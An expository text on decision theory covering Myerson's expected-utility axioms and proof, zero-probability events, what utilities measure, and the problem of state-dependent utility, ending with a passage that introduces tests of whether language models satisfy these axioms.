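The same idea helps explain why the maxmin rule seems prudent. In Ellsberg's urn, the worst case for a bet on black is that there are no black balls, and the worst case for a bet on "red or yellow" is that there are no yellow balls, but the urn cannot lack both colors. The rule would be good advice if an opponent filled the urn after seeing the bettor's choice, but Ellsberg's urn is filled before she chooses.

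Myerson's explanation is plausible for people who answer quickly. If they are following a habit that doesn't fit the problem, many should change their answers once they see that nobody can exploit them. The explanation is harder to apply to Savage, who knew the arguments for the axioms as well as anyone and, by Ellsberg's account, still preferred the bets with known odds.

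## How the axioms together produce expected utility

Someone who has heard the objections and still accepts Axioms 1.1 to 1.7 must rank lotteries by expected utility. Myerson's Theorem 1.1 states that the axioms hold if and only if there are a utility u(x,t) for each prize x in each state t, and a probability p(t|S) for each state t given each event S, such that

f ≽_S g if and only if EU(f|S) ≥ EU(g|S), where

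EU(f|S) = Σₜ p(t|S) Σₓ f(x|t)u(x,t).

The inner sum is the average utility of f's prizes in state t. The outer sum averages these utilities over the states in S, weighting each state by its probability.

In every state, the best prize has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, which only fixes the scale. The probabilities also obey the chain rule, p(R|T) = p(R|S)p(S|T), whenever R lies within S and S within T. A prize may have different utilities in different states because the theorem does not assume state neutrality.

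### Measuring utilities and probabilities

Myerson's proof first shows how to find these numbers by asking questions. Suppose the market holds a raffle whose prizes are $50, an umbrella to use tomorrow, and nothing. Tomorrow will be either rainy or dry. Whatever the weather, the ice-cream vendor likes $50 best and getting nothing least, but the umbrella is more useful to her in the rain.

We first ask her to suppose she knows it will rain, and to say what chance β of $50, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good as the umbrella. Continuity guarantees that there is such a chance, and monotonicity that there is only one. She answers 0.6, so u(umbrella, rain) = 0.6. For dry weather she answers 0.3, so u(umbrella, dry) = 0.3.

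To find her probability of rain, we ask her what chance γ of winning $50 on the roulette wheel would be as good as a bet that pays $50 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. She answers 0.4. Assuming, as before, that $50 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one, p(rain|Ω) = 0.4 and p(dry|Ω) = 0.6.

| Lottery | Utility in rain | Utility in dry weather | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
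| The umbrella for certain | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| An even chance of $50 or nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The umbrella in rain, an even chance of $50 or nothing in dry weather | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

If she knew it would rain, she would take the umbrella over the even chance of $50. Today she prefers the even chance, because the umbrella is worth only 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Her three answers determine how she ranks every lottery over these prizes. With five prizes and ten states, 39 answers are enough if we know the best and worst prize in each state and she gives no event a probability of zero. Those answers give us three utilities for each state and nine probabilities.

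Decision analysts use questions like these in practice. Sarin and Wakker (1996) build a set of axioms around them in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*. They assume expected utility for the roulette wheel and add conditions that keep a person's answers from contradicting one another. Under these conditions, if two events can't both happen, and a bet on the first is as good as a chance p and a bet on the second is as good as a chance q, then a bet on "either" must be as good as a chance p + q.

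Myerson doesn't need a separate axiom to make the probabilities add up to 100%, because this follows from objective substitution. The maxmin bettor from the baseball example violates that axiom. She considers a bet on each league only as good as a 40% chance of winning, although one of the leagues is certain to win. Her answers add up to 80%, so they aren't probabilities.

Sarin and Wakker's approach requires preferences over fewer options than Myerson's. A bet in their model pays a prize in each state, never a roulette ticket, and the person need not consider every way of assigning prizes to states. But their approach also requires her to be indifferent between two gambles whenever each prize is equally likely under both. The vendor violates this condition. "The umbrella if it rains, otherwise nothing" is worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to her, while a 40% chance of the umbrella on the wheel is worth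 only 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.168. She prefers the first because it gives her the umbrella when she needs it.

### The proof, step by step

Let a₁ be the lottery that gives the best prize in every state, and a₀ the one that gives the worst. Since there are finitely many prizes, completeness and transitivity guarantee that each state has a best and a worst prize. By the interest axiom, a₁ is strictly better than a₀ in every state. Strict subjective substitution extends this to larger events by adding one state at a time, so a₁ ≻_S a₀ for every event S.

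The proof shows that the decision-maker is indifferent between any lottery and some mixture of a₁, which gives the best prize in every state, and a₀, which gives the worst prize in every state. It uses two other kinds of lottery to get there. Let b(t) be the lottery that gives the best prize in state t and the worst prize in every other state. Let c(x,t) be the lottery that gives prize x in state t and the worst prize in every other state. For example, if the worst prize is nothing, c(umbrella, rain) gives an umbrella if it rains and nothing otherwise.

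1. **From prizes to bets.** If it rains, c(umbrella, rain) is as good as a 60% chance of holding the bet on rain, by the definition of u. If it is dry, both pay nothing for certain, so relevance makes them equally good. By subjective substitution, they are equally good given any event. In general, c(x,t) ~_S u(x,t)b(t) + (1−u(x,t))a₀.
2. **From bets to known chances.** By the definition of p, the bet on rain is as good as a 40% chance of a₁. By objective substitution, we can put that chance in place of the bet in step 1. So c(umbrella, rain) is as good as a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance of a₁, and c(umbrella, dry) is as good as a 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% chance.
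3. **Splitting the lottery.** The umbrella for certain consists of "the umbrella if it rains" and "the umbrella if it is dry". We cannot simply add the two, because the weights in a mixture must add up to 1. Myerson therefore first mixes the lottery with a₀, giving it a weight of 1/|Ω|, where |Ω| is the number of states. Here the weight is 1/2, and ½[umbrella] + ½a₀ is the same lottery as ½c(umbrella, rain) + ½c(umbrella, dry). Both give her an even chance of the umbrella whatever the weather.
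4. **Putting the pieces together.** By objective substitution, this mixture is as good as a ½ × 24% + ½ × 18% = 21% chance of a₁. For any lottery f, the chance is EU(f|S)/|Ω|.
5. **Comparing.** The same steps turn an even chance of $50, mixed equally with a₀, into a 25% chance of a₁. Since a₁ is strictly better than a₀, monotonicity makes 25% better than 21%.
6. **Removing a₀.** We mixed both lotteries with a₀ in the same proportion. Independence, which follows from 1.5A and 1.5B, lets us take it out again without changing the ranking. So the vendor prefers the even chance of $50 to the umbrella.

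Transitivity links these steps, and the proof has now used every axiom. Buchak's risk-weighted chooser would reject the step that replaces part of a mixture with its equivalent. Even if she is indifferent between a prize and some chance of a₁ on their own, she may not be when they are parts of a larger gamble.

The converse is easier to prove. Preferences that follow the formula are complete and transitive because they rank lotteries by numbers, and they satisfy relevance because EU(f|S) depends only on what f gives in S. The expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, which gives monotonicity, continuity and objective substitution. Interest holds because every state has a prize with utility 1 and another with utility 0. Subjective substitution holds because, by the chain rule, the expected utility of f given "S or T" is a weighted average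 of its expected utilities given S and given T.

Other proofs reach the formula in a different order. Ozaki's *A Proof of Anscombe and Aumann's Theorem* (2014) starts with a result that Israel Herstein and John Milnor published in 1953. It assigns every lottery a number, such that the number for a mixture is the weighted average of the numbers for its parts. Ozaki then describes each lottery by its utility in each state and shows that its overall number is an average of those utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. His proof also covers infinitely many states, for which a weight of 1/|Ω| makes no sense. Myerson's proof is limited to finite sets, but it derives every number from a question that someone could answer.

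### The chain rule and events of probability zero

The chain rule connects the vendor's probabilities given different events. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.4, and if she knew it would rain, she would give thunder a probability of 0.25. The rule then requires her to give rain with thunder a probability of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

The rule follows from the axioms by the same kind of replacement as in the proof. If it rains, the bet on rain is sure to win, so a bet on thunder is as good as a 25% chance of holding the bet on rain. If it stays dry, the bet on thunder and the 25% chance of holding the bet on rain both pay nothing, so they are equally good by relevance. By subjective substitution, they are therefore equally good today. The bet on rain is as good as a 40% chance of $50, so by objective substitution the bet on thunder is as good as a 10% chance of $50.

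When p(S|T) is above zero, dividing both sides of the rule by it gives p(R|S) = p(R|T)/p(S|T), the usual formula for updating probabilities. When p(S|T) is zero, the rule becomes 0 = p(R|S) × 0, which is true for any value of p(R|S), so the vendor's probabilities given S depend on a separate judgement.

Axiom 1.6B allows events to have zero probability because it requires a strict preference in both cases. If one strict preference and one tie were enough, a vendor would have to prefer $50 for certain to $50 unless it snows, which would imply that snow has a positive probability even in July.

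A conditional-probability system contains a probability distribution for every event, including events of probability zero, and these distributions obey the chain rule. Siniscalchi traces such systems to a 1955 paper by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. For July, the vendor might give dry weather a probability of 0.7, rain 0.3 and snow zero. Given snow, she might give light snow a probability of 0.9 and heavy snow 0.1. The second distribution applies only if it snows, which would show that the first was wrong.

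We can think of the system as the limit of ordinary probabilities. If snow has probability ε, with light snow at 0.9ε and heavy snow at 0.1ε, the probability of light snow given snow is 0.9 and stays there as ε shrinks to zero. But the vendor does not use the second distribution to break ties today, so her preferences still satisfy continuity.

Game theorists need these probabilities to judge threats. Suppose a rival is thinking of opening a stall beside the vendor's, and the vendor is certain he won't. If he does, she can start a price war or share the market.

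| Her response if he opens | Her utility if he has little money | Her utility if he has plenty |
|---|---|---|
| Price war | 1 | 0 |
| Share the market | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Today, she considers both plans equally good, because she is certain that she won't need either. She can't use an ordinary probability distribution to decide what to do if he opens, since the probability that he has little money, given that he opens, would be 0/0. A conditional-probability system includes that probability. If it is 0.3, a price war is worth 0.3 and sharing is worth 0.5, so she would share. If the rival knows this, he has no reason to fear a price war, and he will open the stall if that fear was all that kept him away. So her beliefs conditional on his opening affect whether she was right to give it probability zero.

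Myerson's *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986) uses such a system to define an equilibrium for games in which players communicate through a mediator. The equilibrium requires that, under this system, no player could ever expect to gain by manipulating reports or actions, even after an event of probability zero.

These beliefs are much harder to measure than the vendor's probability of rain. Siniscalchi (2022) discusses a game that Ann ends at her first move, so that Bob never plays. If we offer her a side bet on what Bob would do, she knows that nobody will settle it, so the money gives her no reason to answer truthfully. Myerson's question about γ still makes sense for such an event, but we have to take Ann's answer on trust.

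Myerson also asks for more of these beliefs than a decision may require. In a 2020 version of his paper on structural preferences, Siniscalchi describes Apple as certain that no competitor will develop a foldable phone, though it recognizes that Samsung or Huawei might surprise it. Apple knows what it would believe after either surprise, but it has no view on which would be more surprising. Myerson's axioms require it to have one, because "Samsung or Huawei succeeds" is an event, and Apple must have a probability for each company's success given that event. Siniscalchi's theory doesn't require such a view. It ranks one plan strictly above another only if every ordering of the surprises that fits Apple's beliefs supports the ranking, so it leaves some plans unranked. This extends the dispute over completeness to beliefs that the person may never use.

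### What the utilities do not measure

The vendor can act "as if" she wants to maximize an expected value, as MIT OpenCourseWare puts it, by following a rule of thumb or copying an experienced neighbour.

Her actual beliefs and desires might even be quite different from the ones in the formula. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we could represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, even though it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty while leaving his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

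The claim that nobody could be in such a state, because wanting something is partly being disposed to pursue it, needs its own defence. It is a claim about psychology or about the meaning of "want", and the theorem has no premise about people's minds apart from their preferences.

Utility doesn't measure welfare either. The vendor's utility of 0.6 for the umbrella in the rain means that it is as good to her as a 60% chance of $50, not that it would make her 60% as happy. A smoker may assign a higher utility to a cigarette than to a walk, even though the walk would do her more good. We also can't use these numbers to compare people. A millionaire and a beggar in the raffle would both assign $50 a utility of 1 because it is the best prize on offer.

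The theorem also doesn't imply that people are selfish. If the vendor would rather see her assistant paid than keep the money, paying him has the higher utility for her. Maximizing her expected utility means acting on her preferences, which can be generous.

These limits don't make utility arbitrary. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* argues that preferences in economics, as in ordinary life, are subjective states that help explain a person's choices but are distinct from them. On this view, the numbers describe how the vendor actually ranks her options, even if she has never thought in numbers.

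### Whether "as if" gives a reason to maximize

Many philosophers have hoped that theorems like Myerson's would justify maximizing expected utility. The argument is that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and that anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer, so we ought to be expected-utility maximizers.

Meacham and Weisberg object that the axioms do not show that people ought to maximize expected utility given their actual beliefs and desires. Suppose that, given what Jones really believes and wants, drinking the whisky in front of him has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. If his preferences fit together the way a puritan's would, he satisfies every axiom, and the argument gives him no reason to drink the whisky. It shows only that he ought to be representable as maximizing expected utility for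 some set of beliefs and desires, which need not be his own.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a related objection about beliefs in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), pointing out that preferences satisfying such axioms also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg give a formula that replaces each probability p below 1 with 1/(1−p) − 2. The vendor's degree of belief in rain is then about −0.33 instead of 0.4, and in dry weather 0.5 instead of 0.6. These numbers are not probabilities, since one is negative and they don't add up to 1, but they rank events in the same order of likelihood. If she combines them with utilities by a rule that first converts them back to probabilities, she makes the same choices, so we cannot tell from her preferences alone which set of numbers is right.

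Zynda responds that only the features common to all such representations are real. On his view, the vendor does think dry weather is more likely than rain, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this leaves out too much. People hesitate longer over a bet when the two events seem almost equally likely, which is hard to explain if only the order of likelihood is real. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines when two representations describe different states of mind and when they are just different notations, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

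We could close the gap by defining a person's utilities and probabilities as whatever numbers the theorem assigns to her. Jones's real utilities would then be the puritan's, and he would maximize expected utility. But so would everyone else who satisfies the axioms, so telling them to maximize it would no longer be advice. We could also weaken the conclusion to say that people ought to act as if they were maximizing expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think this makes the theorem pointless, because the conclusion only repeats the premise that people's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms.

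A defender of the theorem can accept the weaker conclusion and still find it useful. The premises of any valid proof already contain its conclusion, but people often can't see it there. The vendor might accept every axiom, give the three answers about the raffle, and still choose the umbrella over an even chance of $50. The proof shows her that she can't consistently do all of this. It also shows that anyone who recommends different choices has to reject an axiom, as Buchak rejects objective substitution. Rules that recommend the same choices, such as the one with a negative degree of belief in rain, differ from expected utility only in how they describe the vendor's thinking.

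This is enough for most of game theory, which uses the theorem to predict choices or to advise on them. The theorem can also be used to measure beliefs, and Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, argues that we should read Frank Ramsey's early version this way. Such measurement works only if people's choices do reflect their beliefs and desires, so it cannot also prove that choices should reflect them.

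The reply doesn't help with Jones. To criticize him, we need a further principle connecting what he prefers with what he believes and wants. Meacham and Weisberg favour defending such principles the way philosophers defend ethical ones, by weighing their advantages and testing them against particular cases. The philosopher Martin Peterson instead takes a person's probabilities and utilities as given and proposes axioms that imply the rule of maximizing expected utility. The forum post *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* quotes his example of a forty-year-old woman who asks for advice about a divorce. A traditional decision theorist can only tell her to make her preferences consistent, including the preference about divorce that she is asking about.

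Myerson's procedure lets her start with simpler questions, about how likely she thinks various results are and how she would feel about each, and then work out which choice fits her answers. The advice she gets will be only as good as those answers. If, like Jones, she prefers things that she doesn't really want, the calculation will carry that mistake into the advice about the divorce.

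## State neutrality: whether a prize is worth the same in every state

A vendor who wants an umbrella more in the rain than on a dry day satisfies every axiom Myerson needs for his expected-utility theorem but violates his optional Axiom 1.8, state neutrality. The axiom applies when lotteries f and g each offer the same chances in state r as in state t, so that f(x|r) = f(x|t) and g(x|r) = g(x|t) for every prize x. If f ≽_{r} g, the axiom requires that f ≽_{t} g.

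In the raffle, she considered the umbrella as good as a 60% chance of $50 if it rained, but only as good as a 30% chance if it stayed dry. She therefore prefers the umbrella to an even chance of $50 if she knows it will rain, but prefers the even chance if she knows it will be dry. Each option offers the same chances in both kinds of weather, so this reversal violates the axiom.

She still ranks the prizes in the same order in both states, with $50 first, then the umbrella, then nothing. State neutrality also requires the relative gaps between them to stay the same. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, explain that Savage's P3 only keeps the order the same, and that his P4 is mainly responsible for keeping the relative gaps the same. Myerson can cover both with one axiom because his lotteries include gambles with known odds.

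Myerson makes the state neutrality axiom optional because people may value the same prize differently in different states. It is rational, for example, to want an umbrella more when it rains. Wakker and Zank give the example of health insurance, where the value of money depends on whether the person is ill.

If the axiom holds, a prize that is as good as a 60% chance of the best prize in one state is as good as that chance in every state. We can then write its utility as u(x) instead of u(x,t), which gives the simpler formula that most economists use.

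### Trading probability against utility

More than one set of probabilities and utilities can reproduce the same preferences. According to Myerson's Theorem 1.2, if p and u represent a person's ranking given S, then q and v represent the same ranking if and only if there are a positive number A and a number B(t) for each state t such that

q(t|S)v(x,t) = A·p(t|S)u(x,t) + B(t)

for every prize x and every state t in S.

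One direction is easy to prove because the expected-utility formula uses probabilities and utilities only as products. Replacing each product p(t|S)u(x,t) with the right-hand side of the equation multiplies the value of every lottery by A and adds the sum of the B(t). This sum is the same for all lotteries, since each one's probabilities within a state add up to 1, so the ranking does not change.

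To prove the other direction, Myerson uses the fact that both formulas give a mixture the average of its parts' values. Two such formulas can give the same ranking only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Comparing lotteries that differ in a single state then gives the equation for that state.

Suppose the ice-cream vendor thinks good and bad weather are equally likely, and her utilities in either weather are 1 for +$50, 0.6 for $0 and 0 for −$50. We could also describe her as giving good weather a probability of 0.8 if we multiply all her utilities by 0.625 in good weather and by 2.5 in bad weather. The products of probability and utility stay the same, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5.

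| Probabilities of good and bad weather | Utilities in good weather | Utilities in bad weather | Value of ordering | Value of not ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Two descriptions of her imply the same choice about every lottery, including her decision not to order the ice cream. In one, she has no idea whether it will rain or be sunny. In the other, she is fairly confident of sunshine, but money matters four times as much to her when it rains.

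Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) gives a recipe for producing such descriptions. For each state, we choose any positive number γ(t), divide the utilities in that state by it, and multiply the state's probability by it. We then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The numbers 1.6 and 0.4 give the second row of the table. Because any positive numbers will do, we could give good weather any probability strictly between 0 and 1 and still reproduce all the vendor's choices.

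### Unique probabilities by convention

Theorem 1.3 seems to remove this freedom. If a person's preferences also satisfy Axiom 1.8, and we allow only utilities that do not depend on the state, then her probabilities are unique, and so are her utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

To prove this, let the best prize exceed the worst by 1 according to u and by D according to v. Subtracting the equation in Theorem 1.2 for the worst prize from the one for the best cancels B(t) and leaves q(t|S)D = A·p(t|S). Summing over the states in S gives D = A, so q(t|S) = p(t|S).

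This works only because D is the same in every state. In the second row of the table, the best prize exceeds the worst by 0.625 in good weather and by 2.5 in bad weather, so the theorem excludes that description. But both descriptions represent the same preferences, so the vendor's preferences satisfy Axiom 1.8 under either one. Multiplying all the utilities in one state by the same positive number does not change how she ranks gambles in that state.

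Preferences that satisfy state neutrality can always be described with a state-independent utility function, but this does not prove that prizes are worth the same to the person in every state. The axiom requires only that the person rank the same two gambles the same way in the rain as in dry weather. It does not compare $50 in the rain with $50 in dry weather, and neither do Myerson's conditional preferences, which always rank lotteries given the same event.

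Karni calls it a convention to assume that a prize has the same utility in every state. The axioms do not imply this assumption, and no choice among lotteries could refute it. Even if the vendor's beliefs are probabilities and she obeys every axiom, we cannot tell from her choices whether the probabilities in the formula are the ones she believes.

Theorem 1.1 uses a similar convention by giving the best prize a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 in every state. This determines the vendor's probabilities even when she violates state neutrality, as she does in the raffle. With this convention, her answers give rain a probability of 0.4, but if $50 is worth twice as much to her when it rains, the probability is 0.25.

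In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) shows that the same difficulty affects an old test for even odds. Suppose that, for any two prizes x and y, someone is indifferent between getting x if an event occurs and y if it does not, and getting y if it occurs and x if it does not. We would normally conclude that she gives the event a probability of 1/2. But her choices fit a probability of 1/3 equally well if prizes are worth twice as much to her when the event occurs.

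Frank Ramsey tried to avoid the difficulty by starting from an event that the person does not care about for its own sake. Baccelli replies that this mostly assumes the problem away, because we must still assume that prizes are worth the same to her whether or not the event occurs.

### The man whose wife needs an operation

Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Leonard Savage dated 8 January 1971, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987. The letter describes a man who loves his wife very much. She needs a dangerous operation, and he can bet $100 either on her survival or on a coin toss. He may prefer to bet on her survival even if he thinks her chances are exactly even, because the money would mean little to him without her.

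Suppose he thinks she has a 50% chance of survival, and any sum of money is worth a quarter as much to him if she dies. If winning $100 has a utility of 1 when she survives, a $100 bet on her survival is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A ticket that wins $100 on the roulette wheel with probability c is worth c × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.625c. He is indifferent between the two when c is 0.8, so we would conclude from the usual measurement that he gives her an 80% chance of survival.

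If she dies, every sum of money loses the same proportion of its value to him, so he ranks gambles for money the same way in both states. He therefore satisfies state neutrality and all of Myerson's other axioms, so they do not reveal the mistake. Theorem 1.3 gives him a unique probability, which differs from the one he actually holds. If money became worthless to him after her death, he would violate the interest axiom, and we would conclude that he was certain she would survive.

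The mistake does not affect our predictions of his bets until his beliefs change, but then it can. Suppose the surgeon tells him that his chance of survival is 60%, and he believes her. If we assumed that money is worth the same to him in both states, we would expect him to value the bet on survival like a 60% chance on the wheel. He would actually value it like a chance of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), or about 86%.

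Karni reports a similar problem in insurance. An insurer may correctly describe a customer's present choices even if it has the wrong probabilities and utilities. When new information requires a new policy, the insurer may offer her one that she accepts but that gives her the wrong incentives to prevent a loss.

The two descriptions of the husband also describe different states of mind. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that state-dependent versions of expected utility can lead to the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. A man who thinks his wife has an 80% chance of surviving is in a happier position than one who thinks she has a 50% chance, even if they place the same bets.

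Savage answered later that month. He admitted that the difficulty was serious, but he thought it acceptable to reshape a problem to fit his framework, even if that meant departing from common sense. He wrote that he would not mind being hanged if it could be done "without damage to my health or reputation". Similarly, he could imagine the wife dying medically and yet being restored to her husband in good health.

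### Dollars or yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example in 1990 in which the convention leads to two different answers about the same person. A dollar is worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three states holds. The person can exchange money for free at the rate in that state, and within each state her utility is proportional to how much money she has. She is indifferent among three bets, each of which pays $1 in a different state.

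If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she must consider the three states equally likely. But her bets are also equivalent to bets that pay 100 yen in the first state, 125 yen in the second and 150 yen in the third. If we assume instead that a yen is worth the same in every state, she must consider the first state the most likely and the third the least likely, because a bet on a less likely state has to pay more yen to be equally good.

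| Value of $1 | Probability if a dollar has constant utility | Probability if a yen has constant utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 33.3% | 40.5% |
| 125 yen | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| 150 yen | 33.3% | 27.0% |

Her preferences satisfy state neutrality whether all the prizes are in dollars or all are in yen, but Theorem 1.3 gives her the probabilities in the middle column for dollars and those in the right column for yen. Baccelli describes this as a dependence on which currency we happen to choose as the unit of account.

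When the prizes include both dollars and yen, a person's preference between them can depend on the exchange rate. She prefers 110 yen to $1 when a dollar is worth 100 yen, but $1 to 110 yen when it is worth 125. These preferences violate state neutrality, so dollars and yen cannot both have a constant utility for her. The violation doesn't show which currency's utility varies, and both may, depending on what each will buy in each state.

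### Describing the prizes more fully

Savage answered Aumann by redescribing the prizes. The husband wins either "$100 with my wife alive" or "$100 without her", and these are different prizes. This remedy fits Myerson's model well, because Myerson also requires a prize to include everything the decision-maker cares about. Once a prize includes all of that, nothing left in the state seems able to change its value.

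This could give us the right probability if he could consider impossible options. The operation would be a bet that gives him the prize "my wife alive" if it succeeds and "my wife dead" if it fails. We would ask him to compare it with a roulette wheel that decided whether she lived, regardless of how the operation went. If he thinks the operation has an even chance of success, he should be indifferent between the two when the wheel gives her a 50% chance of living.

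But in half the cases where the operation failed, the wheel would have to bring her back to life. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* calls such options incoherent, because they give a person a consequence that contradicts the state in which she receives it. It considers three ways to deal with them and finds that each limits what experiments with choices can reveal about beliefs.

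If each prize specifies whether the wife is alive, the husband can receive it in only one of the two states. If we leave out the incoherent options, which offer a prize in the state that contradicts it, no lottery gives the same chances of each prize in both states. State neutrality then has nothing to apply to, and his probabilities again depend on how we scale his utilities. If we keep those options, we have to infer his beliefs from his preferences about impossible outcomes, such as his wife being alive in the state where she is dead.

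*States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) offers a less detailed way to describe what may happen. A state resolves all uncertainty, but a contingency, as the paper uses the term, need not. The paper defines preferences over options that assign an outcome to each contingency, and an experimenter could at least in principle observe these preferences. This avoids impossible options, but $100 may still not be worth the same to the husband in every contingency.

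### Bets on events that the bettor can influence

Another remedy is to drop the assumption that the decision-maker cannot influence which state occurs. Suppose the vendor can bet on whether she sells all her ice cream by noon. She can park her van at no cost in a busy spot, where she has an 80% chance of selling out, or in a quiet one, where the chance is 30%. She chooses the busy spot if the bet pays for selling out and the quiet one if it pays for having ice cream left.

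The trick of trading probability against utility no longer works. To multiply the utilities by w₁ when she sells out and by w₂ when she does not, we would have to divide the probabilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities must add up to 1 in both spots:

0.8/w₁ + 0.2/w₂ = 1

0.3/w₁ + 0.7/w₂ = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₁ = w₂, so both equal 1, and only the original probabilities fit. With a single spot, there would be one equation in two unknowns and many solutions. Baccelli proves that such a multiplication is impossible whenever her options give her as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states. He traces the main idea to Drèze's 1961 work.

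The result depends on the strong assumptions that the vendor's parking spots cost her the same and that holding a different bet does not change how much a prize is worth to her in each state. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that a person's ability to influence events is not enough in general to identify their beliefs.

The remedy also requires a change to Myerson's model. In *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, Drèze lets the decision-maker choose, along with a bet, a strategy that nobody else observes. To do so, he weakens Anscombe and Aumann's assumption that the timing of a random device makes no difference. Suppose a coin decides which of the two bets the vendor gets. She wants it tossed before she parks the van, so that she knows whether to look for customers or avoid them, but Myerson's notation cannot express this preference.

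Karni builds the actions into the theory. In one of his examples, a person learns the result of a cholesterol test, then decides how much to diet and exercise and what insurance to buy. The insurance is a bet on the person's health, and diet and exercise affect how likely a heart attack is.

Suppose an insurance policy would pay a man enough after a heart attack to leave him exactly as well off as if he had stayed healthy. He would then have no reason to diet unless he enjoyed it, so a worrying test result would not make him more willing to diet. Karni uses this pattern to identify what he calls constant utility bets. If the man's willingness to diet under a policy does not depend on the test result, we can treat the policy's payments as giving him the same utility whether or not he has a heart attack. Two such policies, one better than the other, provide a common utility scale for both states,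 which we can use to measure his probabilities.

This lets us test for constant utility by observing choices, but it requires much more information. The person must rank plans that specify an action and a bet for every possible test result. How much he values extra money in a given state of health must not depend on his diet or on the test. Constant utility bets must also exist, but perhaps no sum would make up for a heart attack, or for the death of the wife in Aumann's example. We also cannot use the method to learn what a spectator believes about a baseball game she cannot influence.

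Baccelli found that influence is not always necessary either. The baseball bettor who prepares for the worst, with probabilities ranging from 0.4 to 0.6, uses 0.4 for an American League win when she bets on that league and 0.6 when she bets against it. These two distributions have the same role in the equations as the vendor's two parking spots, so under the same assumptions we cannot rescale her utilities. She violates Myerson's axioms, yet we can learn more about her probabilities from her choices than we could if she satisfied them. Baccelli cautions that the range may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs.

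### Doing without separate beliefs

Wakker and Zank prefer to accept that we cannot separate probability from utility by looking at a person's choices. Since only the product p(t)u(x,t) affects those choices, they replace it with a single number, V(x,t), and add these numbers over the states. For the vendor, V is 0.5 for +$50, 0.3 for $0 and 0 for −$50 in either kind of weather, whichever row of the table we use.

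These numbers are enough to work out what she will do when she learns something. If an event rules out some states, we drop their terms and compare the remaining sums. Wakker and Zank conclude that the sure-thing principle matters more for this kind of updating than having prior probabilities. Comparing sums cannot rank options given an event of probability zero, because every product in such an event is zero.

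Much of game theory can also be done using only the products of probabilities and utilities. Later in his textbook, Myerson uses Theorem 1.2 to show that two games in which players have private information are equivalent if these products match in the same way. A game between players with conflicting beliefs can therefore be rewritten as one in which their beliefs come from a common prior, as long as their utilities may depend on what each player knows.

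Without state neutrality, we can no longer tell from people's choices what they believe. An experimenter testing whether people overestimate the risk of an illness needs to know their probabilities, and so does a forecaster combining experts' opinions. Baccelli gives the example of a voter who expects a candidate she hates to win but would not care about money if he did. Her bets would suggest that she expects him to lose. He argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices.

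In their survey of state-dependent utility, Drèze and Rustichini suggest using hypothetical preferences when a person cannot influence events. Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed such a method in 1983, in which an experimenter asks people to imagine that the states have particular probabilities. We could ask the husband how he would bet if he knew that his wife had a 50% chance of survival. If he answers that the bet on her survival would be as good as an 80% chance on the wheel, we can work out that money is worth a quarter as much to him if she dies as if she lives. We can then use his actual bets to find out what he thinks her chances are.

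This method works only if the vendor answers truthfully and can imagine a chance different from the one he believes in. An economist who accepts only choices as evidence about beliefs will reject it. But Myerson's model cannot rely entirely on observed choices either, because its conditional preferences include rankings given states that the vendor does not expect to face, such as snow in July.

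## How far language models satisfy the axioms

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Companies now let such systems recommend investments and diagnoses, and researchers have started to test whether their answers satisfy the axioms of expected utility. People soon tire of questions about imaginary bets, but experimenters can put thousands of them to a language model at little cost.

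### Turning an axiom into a test

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models with questions about investments. A typical question offers one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The standard deviation measures how far returns tend to stray from the average. The model must reply "A" or "B". If a model's internal calculations are public, the researchers can read its probability for each letter directly. Otherwise, they usually ask the same question many times and count the answers.

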